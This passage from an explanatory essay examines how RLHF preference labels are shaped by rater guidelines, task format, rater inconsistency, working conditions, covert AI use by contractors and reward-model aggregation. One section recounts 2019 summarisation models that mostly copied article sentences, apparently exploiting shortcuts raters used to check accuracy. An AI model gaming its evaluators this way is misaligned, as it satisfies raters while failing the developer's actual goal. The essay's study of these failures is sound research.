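Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from about 26% to 6%. Raters in the control group, who had a formal question and a brief definition, agreed with each other no more than raters who were asked for their feelings, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts divided their raters. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. A developer who asks for "the more harmless answer" and adds a one-sentence definition is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, even if the question sounds like a request to apply a standard.

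Only the prescriptive group was told to disregard its feelings, so part of the 21-point gap between it and the control group may come from that sentence and not from the guidelines. One sentence is unlikely to explain most of the gap, but the design can't rule that out. Raters in the prescriptive group were also not asked what they personally thought of the posts, so we don't know how many of their labels went against their own opinions.

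Röttger and colleagues see two advantages in a written standard. Outsiders can read it and object to it, and disagreement between raters becomes a sign that something needs fixing, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. To find out which, the developer needs to know what passage the rater had in mind, but raters seldom record this. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) identifies only one earlier method, for detecting antisemitism, that made raters specify the guideline behind each label.

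### Describing an item and judging it

Guidelines often break a judgement into features that a rater can check. OpenAI did this when it replaced "potentially harmful" with narrower questions on topics such as violence and sexual content. If a rule depends only on such features, people could label the features and a computer could apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the rule has been broken.

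The researchers wrote four simple codes covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and online comments. Each code prohibited three features. A meal, for example, broke the policy if it had a high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments.

One group of workers said whether each feature was present, without being told about the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of the three features. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition. Balagopalan and colleagues call the first group's labels "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently, since these workers reported what was in the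 picture rather than what they thought of it.

The workers who only described the items reported something that broke the policy more often than the judges called the item a violation. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. If 60% of describers reported something that broke the meal policy, a 20-point gap would mean that only 40% of judges called the meal a violation, which would reverse the majority verdict. For meals, the two groups differed significantly on 38% of all items and on 63% of those where at least a fifth of the describers disagreed with the majority. For comments, they differed significantly on only 3.5% of items.

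Part of this gap could come from combining three answers. A worker who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will report at least one false feature on 14% of harmless items. But the judges also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the describers did, which combining can't explain. To check whether the describers merely lacked context, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the features were for, such as evaluating whether clothes could be worn in an office, and the gap remained. Asking for reasons before the verdict, or asking whether the item complied instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference.

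The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was broken. Calling a skirt short is at worst a wrong description, while calling it a violation could get somebody into trouble. They did not test this directly, but it fits the finding that raters tended to label close calls as non-violations. The size of the effect calls for some caution because the researchers released the conditions in successive batches instead of assigning each worker at random. They also selected items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present, which probably produced more borderline cases than an ordinary sample would contain.

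Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and compared their predictions with the judges' verdicts on new items. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often misclassified acceptable items as violations. The loss was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On comments, where the results were noisy, changing the labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while moving to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. These comparisons treat the judges' verdicts as correct, which is reasonable if the classifier is supposed to decide as people would. A developer who only wanted a list of features would have no reason to prefer the judges' verdicts.

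A chatbot developer might collect labels such as "contains violent content" and then train a model to refuse anything with that label. If the same gap appears in those labels, the model will refuse more often than its raters would have thought right. Sparrow's raters were asked whether a reply broke a rule, which avoids this problem.

### Teaching raters to answer as the algorithm expects

In those two experiments, people labelled single items, but RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Developers must then also assume a formula for how a rater's choices follow from what the rater values. If people don't choose as the formula predicts, a developer can change the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose in closer agreement with it.

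Their participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid. The van loses a point for each ordinary move, gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long. The researchers considered two main assumptions about how people choose. One, called partial return, is that people prefer the route with the higher score over those moves. The other, called regret, is that they prefer the route that comes closer to the best possible play.

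Suppose route 1 picks up two coins but leads away from the destination, so it scores 2 − 3 = −1. Route 2 has no coins and scores −3, but it gets the van close to its goal. The best final score still possible is 41 after route 1 and 45 after route 2, and 45 was also the best possible at the start. With the same logistic function that Bradley-Terry uses, the two assumptions give opposite predictions:

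partial return: P(route 1 preferred) = σ(−1 − (−3)) = σ(2) = 88%

regret: P(route 1 preferred) = σ(0 − 4) = σ(−4) = 2%

A rater who looks ahead will choose route 2. An algorithm that assumes raters judge by partial return will infer that the moves in route 2 were themselves worth more. Since route 1 differs by having two coins, the algorithm will wrongly lower its estimate of how much the rater values a coin, even though the rater made no mistake.

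Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this. In the first experiment, they displayed the relevant figures beside each route, which isn't possible in a real project because the true rewards are unknown. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise choosing by it. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, without and with each intervention.

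| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Rule taught | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rule taught in one game, used in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question reworded | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Teaching people a rule had a clear effect within one game, but in a new game those who had learned the regret rule did no better than the control group. They found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return, and rated their own ability to apply the rule lower (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7), so the researchers suspect fatigue. Rewording the question to encourage partial return moved people about ten points towards that rule. Rewording it to encourage regret had no measurable effect, though untrained people already followed that rule fairly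 closely. In another version of the game, with random teleportation, neither new wording significantly moved people towards its intended rule, and one significantly moved them towards a different rule.

Each group had only nine or ten people, who each made about 50 choices. The significance tests treat those choices as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than such small groups can support. The researchers also screened people on clear items, replacing anyone who misunderstood the game or preferred a route that ended in a crash. This removed 33 of 60 people in the wording experiment. In the teaching experiment, it removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment made the three groups similar at first, but the uneven removals may have made them different.

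When raters choose by the assumed formula, fewer of their choices push the estimated rewards in a wrong direction, so the algorithm needs less data to find the right rewards. In most of the experiments, rewards learned from influenced choices led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group. An exception occurred when people learned and used partial return in the same game. Their choices fitted the formula better, but the learned rewards were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the formula. Adding a fixed amount to the reward for every move can determine whether the van should finish quickly or keep driving around, but it doesn't change how the formula compares two routes with the same number of moves. Raters can therefore follow the formula closely without giving the algorithm the information it needs.

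Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This distinction holds in the game, because everyone was given the same points and the researchers could check the learned rewards against them. But the people taught partial return were asked "which path has the highest score so far?", which they could answer with arithmetic, rather than which path they preferred. Participants later rated how often they agreed that the path favoured by the rule was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. People applied both rules about equally often, even though they agreed with partial return only about half the time.

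For the career question, asking raters "Which answer would help this person more today?" might favour the five small changes at work, while asking "Which answer leads to a better decision?" might favour preparing to leave. Perhaps each question brings out a different part of what a rater already believes, or perhaps the developer has chosen the answer by choosing the question. In the game, one could compare the results with the true rewards, but the career question has no such rewards to compare them with.

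Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement and keeping them apart. Most people would rather win a lottery than lose it, and many would also say that buying the ticket was a bad decision. These answers are compatible, and together they are more informative than either alone. Collecting both would matter most for tasks with many steps. The researchers note that the different assumptions largely coincide when a chatbot is judged on a single reply, as in most RLHF for language models.

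### Rating one answer or choosing between two

The format of the task can also change answers, even if the instructions stay vague. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in the CoMeDi workshop paper *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 conversations from Anthropic's RLHF data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible replies. Thirty-three postgraduate students at the University of Birmingham judged the replies in two formats. In one, they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, chose the better one or neither, and said how much better it was. Two students judged each item, and the same two judged it in both formats.

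The students were not clearly more consistent in either format, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Developers usually prefer comparisons because they expect people to be more consistent at them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the reply each student's ratings favoured with the student's direct choice. The two matched only 60% of the time. In 28% of cases one format gave a tie and the other a preference, and in 12% the two formats gave opposite preferences. At that rate, a project that switched from ratings to comparisons would reverse about one label in eight, even with the same raters.

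Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, because people don't always repeat their own answers. To separate these from the reversals the format caused, Dsouza and Kovatchev would have needed students to do the same task twice. The 12% is therefore an upper limit on the format's effect.

They also called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, and found that the ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. With two raters per item, though, the overlap would be modest even if some items were contested in both formats. If two students disagree this much on a contested item half the time, only half of the contested items they disagree on in the first format will also produce disagreement in the second, so the overlap can't exceed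 about 50%. The observed 25% is still well below that, which supports the weaker conclusion that an item that looks contested in one format is often not contested in another. A developer therefore shouldn't discard an item as inherently ambiguous on the basis of two opinions.

Whether the rater was a person or a language model also mattered. Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from language models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the two replies. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most pairs of models agreed strongly with each other (kappa above 0.8), but the models agreed only moderately with people. The items on which the models disagreed overlapped by less than 7% with those on which the students disagreed. A developer who used disagreement among such models to find contested items would miss nearly all the items that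 people disagree on.

### What the instructions leave to the rater

Longer guides don't always settle more cases. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl and colleagues, 2025) found that raters have substantial discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that they often use it differently. This discretion is easiest to see where principles conflict. When one principle favours answer A and another favours answer B, raters have to decide how much each principle counts, so two raters can follow the guide faithfully and still reach opposite verdicts.

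Adding principles can make conflicts between them more common. Suppose each principle independently has an 80% chance of favouring answer A over answer B. Three principles would all favour the same answer 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), but ten would do so only 11% of the time. Real principles overlap, so they would conflict less often than this, but a developer that adds principles without ranking them may still leave raters more to decide than before. Where the principles conflict, prescriptive instructions produce data that reflect the raters' priorities, although the developer may believe the data reflect its own.

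Raters' answers also depend on what they know about the purpose of the work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two studies by Treiman and colleagues (2024 and 2025), which found that people often change their responses when they believe they are training a system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. A rater who enjoys a blunt joke might still mark it down because they think a machine shouldn't learn to tell it. Whether that counts as a distortion depends on whether the developer wanted to know what raters enjoy or how they think an assistant should behave.

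Raters can also follow the instructions and still miss the developer's goal. When Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries in 2019, they asked raters to ensure the summaries were accurate. Copying whole sentences from the article is an easy way to be accurate, and raters can check it at a glance. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied, though they had learned to skip irrelevant opening material. Raters liked the results, but the researchers didn't and suspected that the models were exploiting the simple shortcuts raters used to judge summaries.

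The problem was systematic, so more raters would not have fixed it. Agreement among the raters would not have revealed it either, since people who all check for accuracy will all approve of a copied sentence. The researchers noticed it when they compared the raters' choices with their own. With four options to choose from, the choices matched less than half the time.

Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 with the closer supervision described earlier, in which new raters learned the researchers' choices and the reasons for them. Raters and researchers then agreed on 77% of pairs, a clear improvement even allowing for the 50% expected from guessing. The two projects used different tasks, and Stiennon and colleagues changed recruitment, training and monitoring together, so it's impossible to tell how much the explanations contributed. But giving reasons probably helps in a way that a pass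 mark can't, because a rater who hears that a summary should convey the main point, and not merely avoid errors, can apply that to articles nobody has discussed.

The higher figure still measures how closely raters agree with the researchers. Most readers would probably share the researchers' complaint about copied sentences, but fewer would share every preference about length, tone or detail that raters learned from the same feedback.

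### Fewer mistakes or more conformity

An agreement rate doesn't show whether raters have learned to notice something or to give the expected answer. The same increase can come from either. Suppose one of two replies contains an invented quotation. Without guidance, 70% of raters prefer the honest reply, and 94% do after the developer tells them to open the source and check. Now suppose that, for the career question, 70% of raters prefer Answer A, the one with the five small changes. After the developer tells them never to reward a reply that encourages someone to resign, 94% choose it.

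In both cases, the chance that two raters agree rises from 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% to 0.94² + 0.06² = 89%, and the Bradley-Terry gap rises from 0.85 to 2.75. With the quotation, 24 more raters in every 100 notice a fact they would have wanted to know. With the career question, 24 in every 100 record a choice they don't agree with, and the reward model is trained on those choices in the same way as the others.

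Clearer instructions therefore reduce error when an item has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the instructions, which raters may be able to find by checking a source, running a program or asking a doctor. Clearer instructions also reduce error when the developer openly wants its own standard applied, as OpenAI did with emojis and flattery, because a departure from the standard is then a mistake by definition. In that case, the 94% agreement in Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group is a success. When the developer claims to be learning what people prefer on a contested item, the same instructions produce agreement but don't reduce error.

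A developer can find out which of these has happened by collecting raters' personal preferences as well as their answers under the guide. It could have a random tenth of its raters judge a sample of pairs without the guide, or ask raters who have just applied a rule whether they agree with the result, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. If people given the evidence but not the rule reach the same verdict, the guide mostly helped raters see the evidence. If they go back to 70%, the rule caused the difference. Asking for a personal preference first is safer, since someone who has spent a week applying a rule may have come to believe in it. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a shift as large as 24 points, a small expense for a project that already pays for tens of thousands of comparisons.

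## What happens to judgments during the rating work

Raters who have passed a test and learned the guide can still record answers that don't reflect a considered preference. They may have misjudged what the user wanted, run out of time, held no opinion, or let a chatbot choose for them. The training data usually contain only the choice, so the developer can't tell these cases from careful judgments.

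### Guessing what a stranger wants

The rater doesn't know the job, income or family situation of the person who asked for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm, and must infer from one request what kind of help that person wanted. Suppose 60% of the people who send that prompt want to make their present job bearable and 40% want a way out. A conscientious rater will pick Answer A, which suits the more likely wish, and so will most other conscientious raters. If 99% of them do, the Bradley-Terry gap is 4.6, while the users' own choices would have given 0.41. The raters' sensible guesses therefore produce data in which a divided group of users looks almost unanimous.

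Hiring more raters wouldn't help, since they would make the same guess. More context might help. The summary of past chats that Project Lily's reviewers see could show that a user has already tried the small changes. But the reviewers read excerpts of conversations, and OpenAI first filters out names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, as Cox found. A missing earlier message could easily affect which answer is better, though the filtered details seldom do.

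### Deadlines, audits and revised rules

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, which the union ran with the advocacy group TechEquity. Among workers who had an official time estimate for each task, more than half felt that the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Both organisations campaign for better working conditions, and data work includes jobs such as rating search results, so the percentages may not hold for RLHF raters. Still, WebGPT's raters needed about ten minutes per comparison to check references, so a rater with only three minutes would have to judge mostly by how the answer reads.

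Employers also monitor the work. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, according to the news site Futurism, and other reviewers audit what contractors submit. Audits catch careless work, but they also give raters who could lose their jobs a reason to pick the answer they expect the auditor to choose rather than the one they think is better. On a clear item, the two are the same. On the career question, a rater who prefers Answer B but expects the auditor to prefer A may record A. An audit can therefore change the answers of raters who disagree, whereas an entrance test excludes those raters.

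Rating rules can change during the work, as they did at OpenAI during InstructGPT and, by one reviewer's account, during Project Lily. If 80% of raters choose the fuller of two answers under the original guide and 20% do so after a revision, a dataset with equal numbers of labels from before and after will show the fuller answer chosen 50% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the two answers equally, though neither version of the guide implied that they were equally good. Storing the version of the guide with each label would prevent this with almost no extra work.

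### Answers without opinions

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers changed almost at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF has the same problem. In their view, researchers have worked hard on combining raters' answers without first checking that the answers are preferences.

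A rater with a non-attitude about the career question picks an answer because the form requires one. A rater with a constructed preference works out a view on the spot from whatever stands out. She might choose Answer A today because it is practical and Answer B tomorrow because it addresses the unhappiness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such choices carry some information. If she picks A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that. They call an answer a "measurement artifact" when it comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread scale or a reply the rater didn't read. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit their related views.

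Raters can also hold firm preferences but understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each may repeat their answers perfectly, so consistency tests won't reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or checking statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. If raters disagree about what the word means, the developer should rewrite the question rather than train a personalised model for each rater, which would mistake their different interpretations for different values.

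### Testing whether raters repeat themselves

In most preference datasets, raters never see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which they could compare a person's scores for identical or similar material. They counted scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

In PRISM, participants rated answers to prompts they had written themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a user wanted. Among 683 pairs of ratings on nearly identical prompts, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. But in about half of those pairs, the two answers were different texts, which may have deserved different scores. Only 44 pairs involved the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers read these and sorted them by the most plausible explanation for the inconsistency.

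| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

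These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with. The subject matter also influenced the sorting. Ghafouri and colleagues called a swing a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to hold a preference, so all 25 non-attitudes involved greetings or factual questions. Of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative and practical tasks, 13 were constructed preferences and none were non-attitudes. The PRISM results therefore give little support to the claim that raters have no opinion on the value judgments that matter most for alignment. Even the swing in ratings of the greeting may have come from comparison with other answers. PRISM's participants saw several models' answers side by side, so "Hi there!" could look excellent next to three clumsy replies and poor next to three better ones.

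In *PluriHarms*, the source of the other dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to use their own values to rate how harmful 150 prompts were. The scale ran from 0, for a question about Seattle's weather, to 100, for a question about trafficking children across borders. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts to study disagreement. Participants rated requests instead of comparing answers, so the task is closer to safety labelling than to ordinary RLHF.

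No participant rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters' scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. On those pairs, 16.7% of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Without repeats of identical prompts, we can't tell how much of these differences came from the wording and how much from ordinary variation.

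Averaging removed some of the effect. On two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the average scores were 48 and 49. On two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, the averages were identical. But the averages for the reactor pair were 80 and 65, so the change of wording moved the group as well as individuals. A developer with 100 ratings per prompt would have a serious problem only with the reactor pair. A developer that pays for a single rating per prompt, as InstructGPT's researchers did for most comparisons, can't average out individual shifts on any one prompt.

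### Dropping the least consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller figures. They split the 100 raters at the median inconsistency score, so the filter removes about half of them, although the exact number isn't given. They then repeatedly drew panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published 18.6% comes from.

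The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by half that, about 6.6 points.

Changing one label in nine would still matter, but removing this many raters changes some labels on borderline prompts, however the raters are chosen. If 54 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful and a developer drops 50 of the 100 at random, the majority will flip about one time in six. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal, so the 11.3% can't be attributed entirely to inconsistency.

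A more basic question is whether the people removed were really inconsistent. The score doesn't use repeated items. Language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers calculated, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of the rater's scores drawn at random

They interpret an inconsistency near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, score ten prompts, five about crime and five about privacy, with each set running from mild to severe. Ana judges by topic and gives every crime prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20, so her inconsistency is 0. Ben judges by severity and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes, so his inconsistency is about 1.1.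 Each would give the same scores again next week, but the filter would keep Ana and drop Ben, who paid more attention to what each prompt asked for.

So the filter can remove people with stable views, and there is some reason to suspect that it does. Raters with higher inconsistency scores gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness in unstable judgments. But being permissive is also a view about harm, and a filter that mostly removes permissive people works much like an entrance test that turns away type B. Checking raters' demographics probably wouldn't reveal the loss. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, but these and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted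 inconsistency.

Showing raters some of the same items again is a fairer test, because Ben and anyone else with an unusual but settled opinion would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend it. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that raters without a preference don't have to invent one. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

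### Answers that sound right

Raters without an opinion only weaken the signal if they choose at random, but they do more damage if they all follow the same cue. Suppose 60% of raters have real preferences about a pair and split evenly, while the other 40% have none and choose the more confident answer 80% of the time. The confident answer then wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% of the votes, which gives a score gap of 0.49. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the best model writes the confident answer about 130 times as often as the other.

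Confidence can mislead attentive raters as well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with the errors the researchers found themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. They also gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall preference scores. The models were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed, but its cause remains, because a rater notices confidence immediately and needs minutes to check a claim.

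A rater who believes a convincing false sentence may prefer accurate answers and still choose the inaccurate one. Repeating the item won't help, because the sentence will probably sound just as convincing the second time. The developer has to give raters the time and sources to check facts, or have specialists judge accuracy separately.

### Strain that raters share

Judgments may also drift as the work affects the rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer. They predict that strained raters will favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, and delay practical advice.

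They show what would follow if this happened. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would normally prefer a reply, f the fraction of judgments that raters make under strain, and δ the change that strain causes. The share in the data is then

p₀ + fδ

With p₀ = 50%, f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the share rises to 53% and the score gap to 0.12. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the favoured reply's probability to the other's is then about 3.3 times what it would have been without the strain. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift.

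Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of n and their answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent judgments is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

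These values are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any rater's state or shown that strain changes preferences, and they say that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because an exhausted rater might just as well lose patience with emotional language and prefer the shorter reply.

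Their planned pilot measures models, not raters, so it wouldn't settle this. It would collect replies to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, from three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. It would then test whether software can reliably measure the predicted style in those replies. Even a clear result would be little evidence about raters under strain, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for part of Tulu 3's training. A developer could test the idea directly by showing the same raters the same pairs of replies before and after a batch of distressing conversations, using the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

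### Raters who use AI

In September 2026, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* reported that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had been dismissed for using AI to do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* repeats the testimony in more detail. Two of three contractors on OpenAI-related projects said that people had been dismissed for this, and one said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of them, said that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. One worker described "tons" of cases, but some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, so the share could be small or large.

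There seems to be no published figure for how often preference raters use AI. The closest comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 said they had seen answers written by AI. Most of the 44 had relied on signs such as an AI-like style, and only five had used detection software. The survey doesn't show what share of workers used AI, and it covers written answers rather than preference ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tested a way to find unreliable raters without gold labels, partly on preference data, but it used a simulated crowd, so it doesn't show how often real raters use AI either.

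Detection is difficult for the companies too. The leaked rules describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid reviewers to use them. Reviewers are told to look instead for a pattern of clues, such as repetitive phrasing, frequent dashes and very fast work. An honest rater who writes that way could come under suspicion. Most of these clues also appear only in written critiques. If a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends, reviewers can examine only the time taken.

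The effect of AI advice on judgments is better documented. In a preregistered experiment with 410 raters, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them, which moved the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Models also looked better when scored against labels influenced by the suggestions, with F1 scores rising by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

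These raters knew that the suggestions were part of the task. When raters use a chatbot covertly, the developer doesn't know which model supplied the judgment or what instructions it had, whereas it would know both if it used its own AI rater. Covert use may even improve results on ordinary quality checks, because it can raise agreement between raters. If raters split evenly on an item and 30% of them start copying a chatbot that picks Answer A, A's share rises to 65% and the chance that two raters agree rises from 50% to 54.5%.

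A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, described paying no attention and choosing at random, or deliberately choosing the worst answer. This person doubted that it mattered, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is roughly right for a rater who supplies 1% of the labels. If 90% of the other labels on clear items favour the better answer and this rater always chooses the worse one, the share favouring the better answer falls only to 89.1%. But WebGPT's five busiest contractors each supplied roughly 10% of its data. If one of them always chose the worse answer, the share would fall to 81% and the score gap would fall from 2.20 to 1.45.

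A rater who always picks the worst answer is consistent, so they would pass any test based on repeated items, but they would fail a test based on items where one answer is clearly better. A rater who chooses at random would probably fail both tests, and one who copies a good chatbot could pass both.

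## How the reward model turns many judgments into one score

A careful judgment, a guess and a chatbot's recommendation all look the same in the training data, and the reward model combines thousands of them into one way of scoring answers.

### What a comparison leaves out

InstructGPT's raters could mark two answers as equally good, but the researchers dropped those ties before training. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair: 20 prefer Answer A, 10 prefer Answer B and 70 call it a tie. Without the ties, A has 67% of the remaining votes and a score gap of 0.69. If the raters had instead split 67 to 33 with no ties, the gap would be almost the same, even though every rater would have had a preference.

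In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers asked raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so some prompts never produced a comparison. This is sensible because a rater can only guess what the user wanted. But different users probably want different things from an unclear prompt, so skipping it also removes some evidence of disagreement.

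Most of the remaining pairs had only one rater each, so the data can't show whether other raters would have disagreed. The Bradley-Terry loss then uses only the two scores and which response won. It has no term for who judged the pair, which version of the guide they used, how long they took or how sure they were.

### An average over raters and instructions

The reward model therefore learns from an average. For a given pair of answers, the share of judgments that favour A is

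P(A preferred to B) = Σᵢ Σₖ w(i, k) × P(rater i picks A under instructions k)

where w(i, k) is the share of the judgments that came from rater i working under instructions k. The shares add up to 1. With one rater per pair, the reward model in effect takes this average over many similar pairs.

Recruitment and instructions affect different parts of the formula. An entrance test sets the weight w to zero for everyone who fails. WebGPT's five busiest contractors had a combined weight of about one half. A developer who revises the guide halfway through shifts weight from one set of instructions to another. A rule such as "never reward a reply that encourages someone to resign" changes the probabilities.

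The reward model can't distinguish between different sets of judgments that add up to the same total. Suppose raters pick response A over response B 70% of the time. Every rater might lean slightly towards A and pick it seven times out of ten. Or 70% of raters might always pick A while the rest always pick B. Or everyone might have picked A under the original guide and B under the revised one, with 70% of the labels collected before the revision. The loss is identical in all three cases, so the scores are too. But the developer should respond differently to each, because the first is a weak preference, the second is a real disagreement between people, and the third reflects a change of policy.

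Forty raters and two versions of the guide produce 80 unknown probabilities but only one observed total. More comparisons make the estimate of that total more precise, but they don't reveal the 80 probabilities. To separate them, the reward model would need the rater and the guide version as inputs.

### Ranking answers by average win rate

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, their mistakes and the criterion they were applying. They proved that without this context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule that here scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a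 reward model that can give each answer any score.

Training adjusts the scores to minimize the loss, which is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate matches the one in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so an answer with a higher average win rate gets a higher score.

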